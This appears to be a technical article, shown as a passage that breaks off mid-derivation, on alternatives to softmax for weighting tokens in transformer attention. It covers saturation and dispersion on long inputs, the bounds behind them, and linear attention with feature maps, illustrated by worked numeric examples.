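# Alternatives to softmax for weighting tokens in attention, and how they generalise

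## How attention turns scores into weights

A transformer uses attention to move information from one part of its input to another. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's large language models. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and small patches of the picture in an image model. Each token has a vector, a list of numbers that every layer of the network revises. Much of a layer treats each token separately, but attention builds a new vector for each token by mixing in vectors from the others, in proportions that depend on what the tokens contain. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and set these proportions with a function called softmax. Softmax still dominates in large language models, for reasons that *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*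 (Duranthon, Marion and colleagues, 2025) describes as poorly understood.

### Queries, keys, values and heads

An attention layer starts by multiplying the vector $x_i$ of each token by three matrices, which the network learns in training. The products are the token's query, key and value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the query as the information wanted at a position, the key as the information available there, and the value as the information itself. This is similar to a library search, where the query is the search phrase, the key is the catalogue entry, and the value is the text of the book.

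Next the layer compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$. It takes their dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and divides by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in each vector. The result is the score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ is meant to keep scores at a moderate size. Vaswani and colleagues assume that the entries of queries and keys are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product of two entries then has variance 1, and the sum of $d$ such products has variance $d$. At $d = 64$, the size in their base model, a typical dot product would have a magnitude of about 8. They suspected that numbers of this size push softmax into a region where training signals nearly vanish. The division brings the variance back to 1. However, the argument is about random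 vectors, so it does not limit the scores that a trained network produces on an unusual input.

A scoring function then turns the scores into attention weights $a_{ij}$, and the output for token $i$ is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Each such unit, with its own three matrices, is called a head. A layer runs several heads in parallel, joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix. Vaswani and colleagues' base model had eight heads of size 64 in each layer, so that different heads could pick up different relations between the same tokens.

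### Softmax in two steps

Softmax does two separate things. It raises the number $e \approx 2.718$ to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, and it then divides each result by their total, so that the weights sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

Softmax exponentiates each score, then normalises the results by dividing each one by their total. Most alternatives to softmax keep one of these operations and change the other, so it helps to consider them separately.

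For example, a head with $d = 4$ might have the query $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and four tokens whose keys are $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, $(1, 1, 1, -1)$, $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ and $(1, -1, -1, -1)$. The dot products are 4, 2, 0 and −2. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Exponentiation turns these into 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 11.475. Normalisation divides each by that total, giving weights of 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. If the values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40, the output is the weighted sum 6.44 + 4.74 + 2.61 + 1.28, or about 15.1. Real values are vectors, and the head computes the same sum for each entry.

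Because softmax exponentiates the scores, the ratio of two tokens' weights depends only on the difference between their scores. Each token in the example scores one point less than the token before it, so it gets $1/e$ of that token's weight. The ratio is the same whether the two scores are 1 and 2 or 101 and 102.

Normalisation makes each token's weight depend on every token's score. Adding a fifth token with a score of 2 raises the total to 18.864 and lowers the first token's weight from 0.644 to 0.392, although the first token's score is unchanged. The ratios among the original four weights stay the same.

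Adding a constant $c$ to all the scores does not change the softmax weights, as Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) point out in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. The addition multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, and this factor cancels in the division. Software uses this property to prevent overflow by subtracting the largest score from all of them before exponentiating. Multiplying the scores does change the weights. For instance, doubling all four scores in the example raises the first token's weight from 0.644 to 0.865. Many versions of softmax therefore first divide the scores by a number called the temperature, which makes the weights more even when it is large.

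### The general form

To replace softmax, one keeps the queries, keys, values and the final sum, and swaps the function in the middle. Wortsman, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers*, write this as

$$a_{ij} = \phi(s_{i1}, \dots, s_{iL})_j$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens and $\phi$ can be any function from a list of scores to a list of weights. Two special cases cover most of the field. One keeps the normalisation and replaces only the exponential, as Hargenrader, Calvello and Chen (2026), in *Attention Kernels for Learning Maps Between Heavy-Tailed Measures*, do:

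$$a_{ij} = \frac{g(s_{ij})}{\sum_l g(s_{il})}$$

Softmax is the case $g(s) = e^s$. The other special case is pointwise scoring, $a_{ij} = h(s_{ij})$, which computes each weight from its own score alone, sometimes dividing by $L$.

In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) allow any non-negative function of the query and the key to replace $e^{s_{ij}}$, whether or not it depends on their dot product. They choose to apply $\mathrm{elu}(x) + 1$ (equal to $x + 1$ above zero and to $e^x$ below) to every entry of the query and of the key before taking the dot product. Hargenrader and colleagues apply the same function, under the name linear-ELU, to the finished score, which gives different weights.

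Here are the four example tokens again, weighted by softmax and by six replacements without the extra constants that implementations often add.

| Scoring function | Weights of the four tokens | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.644, 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 | 1 | 15.1 |
| Linear-ELU on the score, normalised | 0.471, 0.314, 0.157, 0.058 | 1 | 18.0 |
| elu + 1 on query and key, normalised | 0.360, 0.287, 0.213, 0.140 | 1 | 21.3 |
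| Uniform averaging | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 25.0 |
| ReLU (negative scores become 0), divided by $L$ | 0.5, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 10.0 |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-s})$ | 0.881, 0.731, 0.5, 0.269 | 2.38 | 49.2 |
| Tanh (an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1) | 0.964, 0.762, 0, −0.762 | 0.96 | −5.6 |

### Four properties on which replacements differ

How fast the weight grows with the score matters most when one score is far above the rest. Hargenrader and colleagues compare four functions that all equal 1 at a score of zero and, above zero, are $e^s$, $(s+1)^2$, $s + 1$ and $\log(1+s) + 1$. A token that scores 10 gets about 22,000 times the weight of a token that scores 0 under the exponential, 121 times under the quadratic function, 11 times under the linear one and 3.4 times under the logarithmic one. Sigmoid and tanh level off, so beyond a certain point a higher score barely increases the weight.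 Steep growth helps a head to focus, giving the relevant tokens most of the influence on the output. It also brings the head closer to saturation, the state in which one token takes nearly all the weight and changes in the scores barely change the weights. With the slower-growing functions, adding a constant to every score changes the weights. Adding 10 to the four scores of the example leaves the softmax weights unchanged, but linear-ELU then gives 0.283, 0.261, 0.239 and 0.217, which is nearly an even split.

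An exponential is always positive, so under softmax every token contributes something and none can count against another. ReLU allows a weight of exactly zero, and tanh allows negative weights, which subtract a token's value from the output. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* proves that when weights are non-negative and sum to one, the output is an average that stays within the range of the values. In the example that range is 10 to 40, and the −5.6 under tanh falls outside it. Negative weights also make normalisation harder, because positive and negative terms can cancel and leave a total of zero to divide by. Hargenrader and colleagues admit only strictly positive functions for this reason. A model that writes from left to right must also mask later tokens so that earlier ones can't use them. The usual method is to set the later tokens' scores to minus infinity, which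 the exponential turns into weights of zero. Tanh turns minus infinity into −1, so the software has to drop those tokens from the sum instead.

Without normalisation, a token's weight doesn't depend on other tokens' scores. Adding the fifth token cut the first token's softmax weight to 0.392, but would leave its sigmoid weight at 0.881. The total weight can now grow with the number of tokens, and so can the size of the output. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes sigmoid weights as lying strictly between 0 and 1 with no constraint on their sum. It also lists polynomial attention, which allows negative weights, doesn't normalise them, and limits their size with a scale factor tied to the input's length. Wortsman and colleagues similarly divide ReLU weights by $L$. The $L$ softmax weights sum to one, so they average exactly $1/L$, and dividing by $L$ keeps ReLU weights at about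 that order of size when training starts. This is weaker than normalisation because $L$ doesn't depend on the scores.

The remaining property concerns cost. Softmax needs a score for every pair of tokens, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the work. Some functions avoid this because they factorise into a part that depends only on the query and a part that depends only on the key. The square of a dot product is an easy case. For vectors with two entries,

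$$(q \cdot k)^2 = q_1^2 k_1^2 + 2 q_1 q_2 k_1 k_2 + q_2^2 k_2^2 = \varphi(q) \cdot \varphi(k), \qquad \varphi(x) = (x_1^2,\ \sqrt{2}\, x_1 x_2,\ x_2^2)$$

The function $\varphi$ is called a feature map, and attention whose weights come from such products is called linear attention because its computation can grow in proportion to the input's length. The key's part of the product does not depend on the query, so a layer can sum it over all tokens once and reuse the sum for every query. The exponential has no exact feature map of finite size, as Katharopoulos and colleagues note, so exact softmax cannot use this shortcut.

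### Terms with more than one meaning

Papers use "scoring function" in two senses. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, use it for softmax and whatever replaces it, the sense given above. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* uses it for the earlier step, the dot product or other formula that produces the score, and *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) likewise applies it to the similarity between vectors. The difference can mislead readers about which designs replace softmax. Additive attention, an older design for translation, uses tanh to compute the score but then applies an ordinary softmax, so it is not an example of tanh weights. Likewise, a sigmoid gate that rescales a head's output after the weighted sum does not change the softmax weights.

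The term "linear attention" is also ambiguous. Duranthon and colleagues use it only for the weight $1 + s$, a straight-line approximation to the exponential near zero, and prefer "kernelized attention" for methods with feature maps.

Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, define "saturated attention" as splitting the weight equally among all tokens tied for the highest score and giving the rest exactly zero. Scores of 2, 2, 0 and −1 would yield weights of ½, ½, 0 and 0, and four tied tokens would each get a quarter. The term has little to do with saturation as a fault. Theorists use saturated attention to prove which problems transformers can solve, and *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) describes it as an idealisation of the usual softmax head.

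### Three tests of generalisation

A scoring function can do well on familiar inputs and badly on others. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is tested on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives real-world examples, such as a tumour detector tested on slides from a new hospital or a wildlife classifier tested on photographs from new cameras.

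Much of the work on scoring functions creates such shifts artificially, using in-context learning. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) uses this term for a model's ability to answer a new case of a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. For example, given the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 4 → 9, a model that has inferred the rule should answer 21 for the number 10. To test the model on unfamiliar data, researchers keep the same kind of rule but draw the numbers, or the rule's coefficients, from a wider range than in training.

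Length generalisation means maintaining performance on inputs longer than those seen in training. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) treats it as one form of generalisation beyond the training distribution. It is worth testing separately because extra tokens can cause problems even when each token resembles those seen in training. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies one such problem, dispersion, in which every token's weight decays towards zero as the input gets longer. The test is to train a model on short inputs and measure its error as the inputs grow past the training limit.

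The retrieval test places one relevant token at a random position among irrelevant ones and checks whether the model's answer depends only on that token.

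## Why softmax saturates on large scores and disperses on long inputs

Softmax saturates when a single token gets nearly all the weight, and disperses when no token gets much of it. Both failures follow from the softmax formula, and we can use a little algebra to work out when to expect each.

### The gradient of softmax

Training calculates how the network's error would change if each parameter changed slightly, then adjusts the parameters to lower the error. The query and key matrices affect a head's output only through the attention weights, so how quickly training improves them depends on how strongly those weights respond to the scores.

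For a single query, let $s_1, \dots, s_L$ be the scores of the $L$ tokens, $a_1, \dots, a_L$ their weights, and $Z$ the sum of the exponentials, so that $a_i = e^{s_i}/Z$. A small rise in $s_j$ increases $Z$ at the rate $e^{s_j}$, and it increases the numerator only if $i = j$. The quotient rule gives

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_i} = \frac{e^{s_i} Z - e^{s_i} e^{s_i}}{Z^2} = a_i(1 - a_i), \qquad \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = -\frac{e^{s_i} e^{s_j}}{Z^2} = -a_i a_j \quad (j \neq i)$$

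One formula covers both cases:

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = a_i\,(\mathbb{1}[i = j] - a_j)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[i = j]$ equals 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. *Escaping the Gradient Vanishing* (Wang, Liu and Liu, 2021) shows that a weight responds most to its own score when the weight is one half, where the derivative is 1/4. When one weight nears one, all the others near zero, and every derivative approaches zero. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds a milder case in which just one token's weight is near zero and only the derivatives involving that token vanish.

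In the four-token example of the previous section, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first token has a weight of 0.644, and the derivative of that weight with respect to the token's score is 0.644 × 0.356, or 0.229. Multiplying the scores by five, to 10, 5, 0 and −5, raises the weight to 0.993 and reduces the derivative to 0.0067, about 34 times smaller.

The head's output $o = \sum_i a_i v_i$ responds to a score in a similar way. Substituting the formula above gives

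$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(v_j - o)$$

In a saturated head this is close to zero for every token. The winning token's value almost equals the output, so the bracket is close to zero, and the other tokens have almost no weight. *Echo* (2026) derives the matching result for the query, whose gradient contains the matrix of softmax derivatives as a factor and shrinks with it. The output's response to $v_j$, however, is $a_j$. A saturated head can therefore still learn what to pass on from the winning token, but it can barely learn to shift its weight to other tokens.

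Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in a small image classifier. Most of the gradients through softmax were very small even early in training, and only a small part of the updates got through. Attention also settled on boundaries in the picture before the objects. The objects had larger scores, so the researchers suspected that those scores were already in the flat region.

### How large a lead saturates a head

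Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{s_{\text{top}}}$ shows that the highest weight depends only on how far the other scores trail behind:

$$a_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq \text{top}} e^{-(s_{\text{top}} - s_k)}}$$

If the top token leads every rival by at least $\Delta$, none of the $L - 1$ terms in the sum exceeds $e^{-\Delta}$. Hence

$$a_{\text{top}} \geq \frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

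Naim and colleagues derive this bound and conclude that a lead of about 4 brings the top weight close to one, since $e^{-4}$ is only 0.018. This holds for 5 tokens, where the bound is 0.93. For 40 tokens, the length of their longest training sequences, the bound is only 0.58, because the exponentials of the other 39 tokens add up to 71% of the top token's. The bound is exact when every other token scores exactly $\Delta$ below the top one, and the top weight is higher if some score lower than that.

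Solving for the lead that guarantees a weight $p$ gives

$$\Delta = \ln(L-1) + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The second term is 2.94 for a weight of 0.95. The first grows with the number of tokens.

| Tokens | Top weight if all rivals trail by 4 | Lead that guarantees a weight of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.93 | 4.3 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 5.7 |
| 40 | 0.58 | 6.6 |
| 4,000 | 0.013 | 11.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00005 | 16.8 |

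The figure of 4 is thus too low for most inputs, but this does not refute the diagnosis of Naim and colleagues, because their in-context learning tests use numbers far outside the training range. Their small models embed a number by multiplying a learned vector by it. Leaving position aside, the number 70 then gets 70 times the score of the number 1 in the first layer. Even if the 1 scores only 0.1, the 70 scores 7 and leads by 6.9. The head then outputs little more than the value vector of the 70.

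Ordinary training can also inflate scores. A score is a product of a query and a key, so doubling both projection matrices quadruples it. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) suggests that this quadratic growth causes training to break down once attention scores become large. Researchers first saw this problem in a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, but it also occurs in smaller models at high learning rates. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) proposes a plausible but unproven mechanism in which growing query and key matrices inflate the scores, leading to saturation and unstable training.

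Training may favour saturation even when the task does not require it. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, study a simplified head whose scores and values are trained directly. All weights start equal, and the token with the most useful value gains weight. The added weight brings larger updates to that value, which makes the token more useful still. With the logistic loss, a standard loss for yes-or-no classification, they prove that this token's weight converges to one and the others' to zero, although many other mixtures could produce the same output. Their bound on the other weights falls only with the logarithm of training time, so the drift may be slow. The proof also omits the noise and finite step sizes of real training.

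### Why weights disperse on long inputs

The last column of the table shows a sign of dispersion, since a fixed lead gives a token less weight as more tokens are added. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states as a lemma that a relevant token's lead must grow like the logarithm of the number of tokens to keep its weight constant. If the scores are bounded, the lead cannot grow indefinitely.

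Veličković and colleagues prove what happens then. Suppose every score lies between two constants $m$ and $M$, however many tokens there are. The numerator of any weight is at most $e^M$, and the denominator is a sum of $L$ terms that are each at least $e^m$. The same reasoning with the limits swapped gives a lower bound. Writing $\delta = M - m$ for the spread of the scores,

$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{L} \leq a_k \leq \frac{e^{\delta}}{L}$$

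Both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/L$, so every weight must do the same. Dividing the scores by a temperature $\theta$ replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/\theta$, which changes the constants but not the rate.

The upper bound is loose for short inputs, where it can exceed one. The formula for the top weight gives a sharper version. No rival can trail by more than $\delta$, so

$$a_{\text{top}} \leq \frac{1}{1 + (L-1)\,e^{-\delta}}$$

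This is the saturation bound with the inequality reversed. Where the saturation bound guarantees a minimum weight for a token whose score leads by at least $\Delta$, this one limits the weight any token can get when the scores differ by at most $\delta$.

The lemma also holds for functions other than the exponential. *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) proves the $1/L$ rate for any smooth positive function followed by normalisation, provided that the scores are bounded and the function does not depend on the input's length. The ratio of the function's largest value to its smallest over the range of scores replaces $e^\delta$. This ratio is smaller for functions that grow more slowly. For scores between 0 and 5.69, the exponential can give one token up to 296 times the weight of another, while $s + 1$ can give it only up to 6.69 times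 the weight. Replacing the exponential with a slower-growing function therefore reduces saturation but makes dispersion worse.

### When the scores of a transformer are bounded

Veličković and colleagues prove that the scores inside many transformers do have fixed limits. Their theorem assumes that the input vectors come from a finite set, such as the vocabulary of a language model. A finite set fits inside a closed, bounded region, and the layers that treat each token separately are continuous, so they map that region to another closed, bounded one. Attention outputs are averages of values, so they stay bounded too. Queries and keys therefore stay within limits that hold for every input length, and so do their dot products. By the lemma, for any threshold $\varepsilon > 0$, every weight in the head falls below $\varepsilon$ once the input is long enough.

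The conclusion covers only "global" heads, which attend to the whole input. A head limited to the last 100 tokens never spreads its weight over more than 100 tokens. The conclusion also doesn't apply to heads with a temperature of exactly zero, which give all their weight to the highest score, or to networks with discontinuous layers. The number tasks of Naim and colleagues fall outside the theorem because the input numbers can be arbitrarily large, which is also why they can saturate a head so severely.

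Information about word order does not necessarily prevent dilution. Many language models mark a token's position by rotating its query and key, which leaves their lengths unchanged. *Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) shows that attention with such encodings still dilutes when the inputs are bounded. *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (2026) shows that if no query in an ordinary head is longer than $R_q$ and no key longer than $R_k$, no score exceeds $R_q R_k / \sqrt{d}$ in size, apart from any position term that the model adds. The paper notes that its result for bounded scores is not a theorem about every trained transformer. A penalty that grows with distance can keep weight on nearby tokens at any length, but it does not preserve weight on a relevant token far back in the text.

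Veličković and colleagues also show how dispersion leads to wrong answers. Suppose a single-head model must report the largest item in a list that contains one 7 and many 3s. As the list grows, the weight of the 7 eventually becomes too small for the computer's number format to resolve. The model then gives the same output as it would for a list of only 3s, so it must get one of the two lists wrong. A slower decline, in which the weight of the 7 shrinks like $(\ln L)/L$, would only delay the error.

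Dispersion in one layer can spread to the next. If every token attends evenly to all tokens, every output is the same average, and the next layer has no differences to score. Residual connections reduce this effect in real transformers by adding each token's old vector to its new one. Masking later tokens also helps, because early tokens then average over fewer tokens.

### How wide the scores spread in trained models

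The theorem guarantees that attention eventually disperses, but the length at which this matters grows exponentially with the spread. Veličković and colleagues measured spreads in two older Google models, Gemma 2B and 7B, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average across heads was 5.69 for Gemma 2B and 5.82 for Gemma 7B.

For a given spread of scores, the top weight is largest when one token has the highest score and all the others tie for the lowest. With a spread of 5.69, the top weight among 16 tokens is then $1/(1 + 15e^{-5.69})$, or 0.95. Among 4,000 tokens it is 0.07. An average Gemma head could pick out one token from a short list, but not from the file used to measure its spread.

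Some heads have much larger spreads than average. The spreads ranged from 2.28 to 14.78 in Gemma 2B and from 0.09 to 32.74 in Gemma 7B. With a spread of 14.78, the highest possible weight on one token among 4,000 is 0.998. With a spread of 32.74, one token could hold 0.99 of the weight among a trillion. These weights are upper limits because they assume that all the other tokens tie for the lowest score, which doesn't happen in practice, and the spreads come from a single file. Still, they show that the averages are a poor guide to the few heads a model may rely on for precise lookups.

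Saturation during training may help keep the spread of scores small. Veličković and colleagues suggest that once a head is sharp enough on its training data, the gradient that would push irrelevant scores lower disappears. At 16 tokens, a lead of 5.7 already gives the top token 0.95 of the weight, so widening the lead would gain little. They also point to noisy labels, which discourage very large parameters. A wide spread needs either long token vectors or large query and key matrices. Most transformers rescale the token vectors to a standard length, so a wide spread depends mostly on the matrices, and making them very large encourages overfitting.

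Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, observed dispersion in a working system. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the document in its input that answers a question, using 256 documents at a time. They measured how much of one layer's output came from the right document. This share fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.01 with 10,000, while the output as a whole shrank by only about 36%. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in that layer still gave the right document the highest score for a third of the questions, but the document's share of the output was 0.06. The right document's own score also declined as documents were added, so dispersion was only part of the cause. The commercial model Gemini-3-flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2% correct on the same test, but the researchers could see only its answers, not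 its attention weights.

The content of the extra tokens matters as much as their number. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. A model with 1.5 billion parameters stayed at least 96% accurate when the rest of the input was random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence, but its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at 8,000 tokens or more when the rest was statements in the same format. Across five small models, attention on the right statement predicted the loss far better than input length did.

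This fits the formula. At a spread of 14.78, the top token keeps 0.99 of the weight even after 32,000 bottom-scoring tokens are added. Adding ten tokens that score one point below the top token cuts its weight to 0.21. However, much of the damage in Liu's test came from statements that gave the same river a different code. Such an input contradicts itself, so no weighting method could reliably find the "right" answer. The result shows that a head with well-separated scores can lose little weight to harmless filler, but it doesn't show that dispersion is unimportant.

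### Why curing one failure brings on the other

Larger scores can prevent dispersion on long inputs, but they saturate softmax on short ones. To guarantee a token a weight of 0.95 among 4,000 tokens, its score must exceed every other score by about 11.2. On a 16-token input, the same lead gives a weight of 0.9998, and the derivative $a(1-a)$ is about 0.0002. A lead of 5.7 is enough for a weight of 0.95 among 16 tokens, and the derivative is then 0.0475, about 240 times larger. Some methods try to avoid this saturation by adjusting the temperature or the scale of the scores for each input.

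Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, find a sharp boundary between the two failures. In their simplest model, each token has a similarity of 1 to itself and $\rho$ to every other token, and the head multiplies these by $\gamma \ln L$ to get the scores, where $L$ is the number of tokens. As the input grows, each token ends up averaging over all the others if $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$. If $\gamma$ is above this boundary, each token ends up attending only to itself, and the layer moves no information between tokens. With $\rho = 0.5$, the boundary is at $\gamma = 2$, and in a 1,000-token input a token's weight on itself is 0.03 at $\gamma = 1$, 0.50 at $\gamma = 2$ and 0.97 at $\gamma = 3$. For a million tokens, the weights are 0.001, 0.50 and 0.999.

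The boundary is less abrupt when some tokens resemble each other more than others do. Chen and colleagues prove that there can then be a middle range in which each token attends to a small group of similar ones, so attention can focus without fully saturating. How fast the scores should grow is less settled. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) finds the same two extremes but places the boundary at a power of the length instead of its logarithm. In that model, a longer input brings tokens closer to the query, so the top scores crowd together, whereas Chen and colleagues assume that the gaps between them stay roughly constant.

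Sharper attention makes gradients vanish when one token is clearly ahead, and it also makes the weights too sensitive to small score changes when two tokens are nearly tied. Dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ below 1 raises the largest possible derivative of a weight from 1/4 to $1/(4T)$. Mudarisov and colleagues point out that a small $T$ therefore separates tokens better but makes training less stable. For example, if two tokens score 1.0 and 0.9, their weights are 0.52 and 0.48 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.02$ the weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and raising the second score by 0.2 swaps them.

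Developers of large models often try to keep attention scores from growing out of control. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) compares two common methods. QK norm rescales queries and keys to a standard size, with a learned factor, before the head takes their dot product. QK clip scales a head down whenever its largest score passes a threshold, typically 30 or 100. Such limits can interfere with heads whose large scores serve a purpose. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a limit of 100 would rescale about 27 heads in the model it studied, although their scores were not growing. The largest scores belonged to "attention sinks", heads that put most of their weight on one token, often the first. These maximum scores cannot be compared with the Gemma spreads, because a head can have a high maximum and still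 have a narrow spread.

Limiting scores also seems to hurt performance on long inputs. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 comparable models of about 7 billion parameters and then extended them to longer inputs. Adding QK norm to the design of Meta's Llama 3 and moving another normalisation step lowered results on HELMET, a set of long-input tasks, by 3.8 points. Undoing both changes in the Olmo 3 design raised results by 6 points. The comparison changes two things at once, but Bertsch and colleagues found that using QK norm mattered most. They could not remove QK norm alone, because models with the moved normalisation step and no QK norm failed during training.

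### When saturation does no harm

Saturation harms a head only when it needs more than one token or picks the wrong one. If the task is to copy the code that follows a name, or to return the largest number in a list, the ideal output is a single token's value. A top weight of 0.999 is then better than 0.6, and the missing gradient does no harm because the weights are already right. Naim and colleagues accept that such tasks can benefit from softmax's concentration. A layer can also read several tokens through several saturated heads, if each picks a different one.

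Other tasks require combining information from several tokens. Checking whether every number in a list is positive requires looking at all of them, and fitting a straight line requires at least two examples. A head that attends only to the largest number can't do either task alone.

Even in a lookup task, saturation is safe only while the right token has the highest score. If an unfamiliar input gives an irrelevant token a lead of 10, the right token's weight is at most 0.00005, and the head outputs almost entirely the wrong value. Further training on that input would correct the scores only slowly, because the derivative of the right token's weight with respect to any score is no larger than the weight itself.

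## Linear attention: replacing the exponential with a product of feature maps

Linear attention was introduced to reduce the computation needed for long inputs, not to fix saturation. It compresses the tokens into one small table of numbers that is used for every query, which avoids scoring every pair of tokens. This requires giving up the exponential, so large scores no longer produce extreme weights, but moderately large scores no longer produce sharp weights either.

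### From pairwise weights to a running state

If the feature map $\varphi$ turns a vector with $d$ entries into one with $C$ entries, called features, the normalised weights are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\varphi(q_i) \cdot \varphi(k_j)}{\sum_l \varphi(q_i) \cdot \varphi(k_l)}$$

The head's output is still the weighted sum of the values. Since $\varphi(q_i)$ appears in every term of both the numerator and the denominator, it can move outside the sums:

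$$o_i = \frac{\left(\sum_j v_j\, \varphi(k_j)^\top\right) \varphi(q_i)}{\left(\sum_l \varphi(k_l)\right) \cdot \varphi(q_i)}$$

The layer computes the sums $\sum_j v_j\, \varphi(k_j)^\top$ and $\sum_j \varphi(k_j)$ once and reuses them for every query. Each term $v_j\, \varphi(k_j)^\top$ in the first sum is a matrix that holds the product of every entry of the value with every feature of the key.

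In a model that writes from left to right, token $i$ may use only the tokens up to $i$. The two sums then become running totals, which the layer updates once per token:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + v_i\, \varphi(k_i)^\top, \qquad z_i = z_{i-1} + \varphi(k_i), \qquad o_i = \frac{S_i\, \varphi(q_i)}{z_i \cdot \varphi(q_i)}$$

The four-token example from the first section shows that the reordering doesn't change the output. The feature map elu + 1 turns an entry of 1 into 2 and an entry of −1 into 0.368. The four mapped keys sum to $z = (8, 6.37, 4.74, 3.10)$. Multiplying each mapped key by its value (10, 20, 30 or 40) before adding gives $S = (200, 134.7, 85.8, 53.1)$. The mapped query is $(2, 2, 2, 2)$, so the output is $947.2 / 44.4$, or 21.3. This is the same output as before, computed without finding a weight for each token.

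A model that reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size state is a recurrent neural network (RNN), the type of model that transformers largely replaced in language processing. This is why Katharopoulos and colleagues titled their paper *Transformers are RNNs*.

Updating the state token by token suits text generation, which produces tokens one at a time, but it is slow in training because GPUs work best on large matrix products. The usual solution, described in *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024), is to split the input into chunks, compute ordinary pairwise products inside each chunk, and pass only the state from one chunk to the next.

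### What the reordering saves

Softmax attention takes about $L^2 d$ multiplications to compute the scores of $L$ tokens and another $L^2 d$ to sum the weighted values. With 10,000 tokens and a head of size $d = 64$, that is 12.8 billion multiplications. Linear attention with $C$ features takes about $LCd$ to build the state and another $LCd$ to read it. With 64 features, that is 82 million, or 156 times fewer. At 20,000 tokens, softmax attention takes 51.2 billion multiplications and linear attention takes 164 million.

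The memory saving is even larger when a model generates text. A softmax head must keep the key and value of every earlier token, which amounts to 1.28 million numbers after 10,000 tokens. The state of the linear head holds 4,160 numbers regardless of the text's length.

The saving depends on the number of features, $C$, being small. The feature map of the squared dot product has about $d^2$ features, or 4,096 when $d = 64$. Katharopoulos and colleagues note that it therefore reduces computation only when the input has more than $d^2$ tokens.

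In their tests, a linear model generated images of handwritten digits 317 times faster than a softmax model and was only slightly worse at predicting the pixels (0.644 bits per pixel against 0.621). But the softmax model recomputed the earlier keys and values for every new pixel, and storing them is much faster. In speech recognition, the linear model got 8.1% of speech sounds wrong, compared with 5.1% for softmax.

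### The main feature maps

Katharopoulos and colleagues chose elu + 1 as the feature map because it is always positive and, unlike ReLU, has a nonzero gradient when its input is negative. They did not try to imitate the exponential.

Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Attention with Performers*, approximate the exponential by random sampling. Let $\omega$ be a vector whose entries are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and scale $q$ and $k$ so that their dot product is the score. Then

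$$e^{q \cdot k} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, e^{\omega \cdot q - \|q\|^2/2} \; e^{\omega \cdot k - \|k\|^2/2} \,\right]$$

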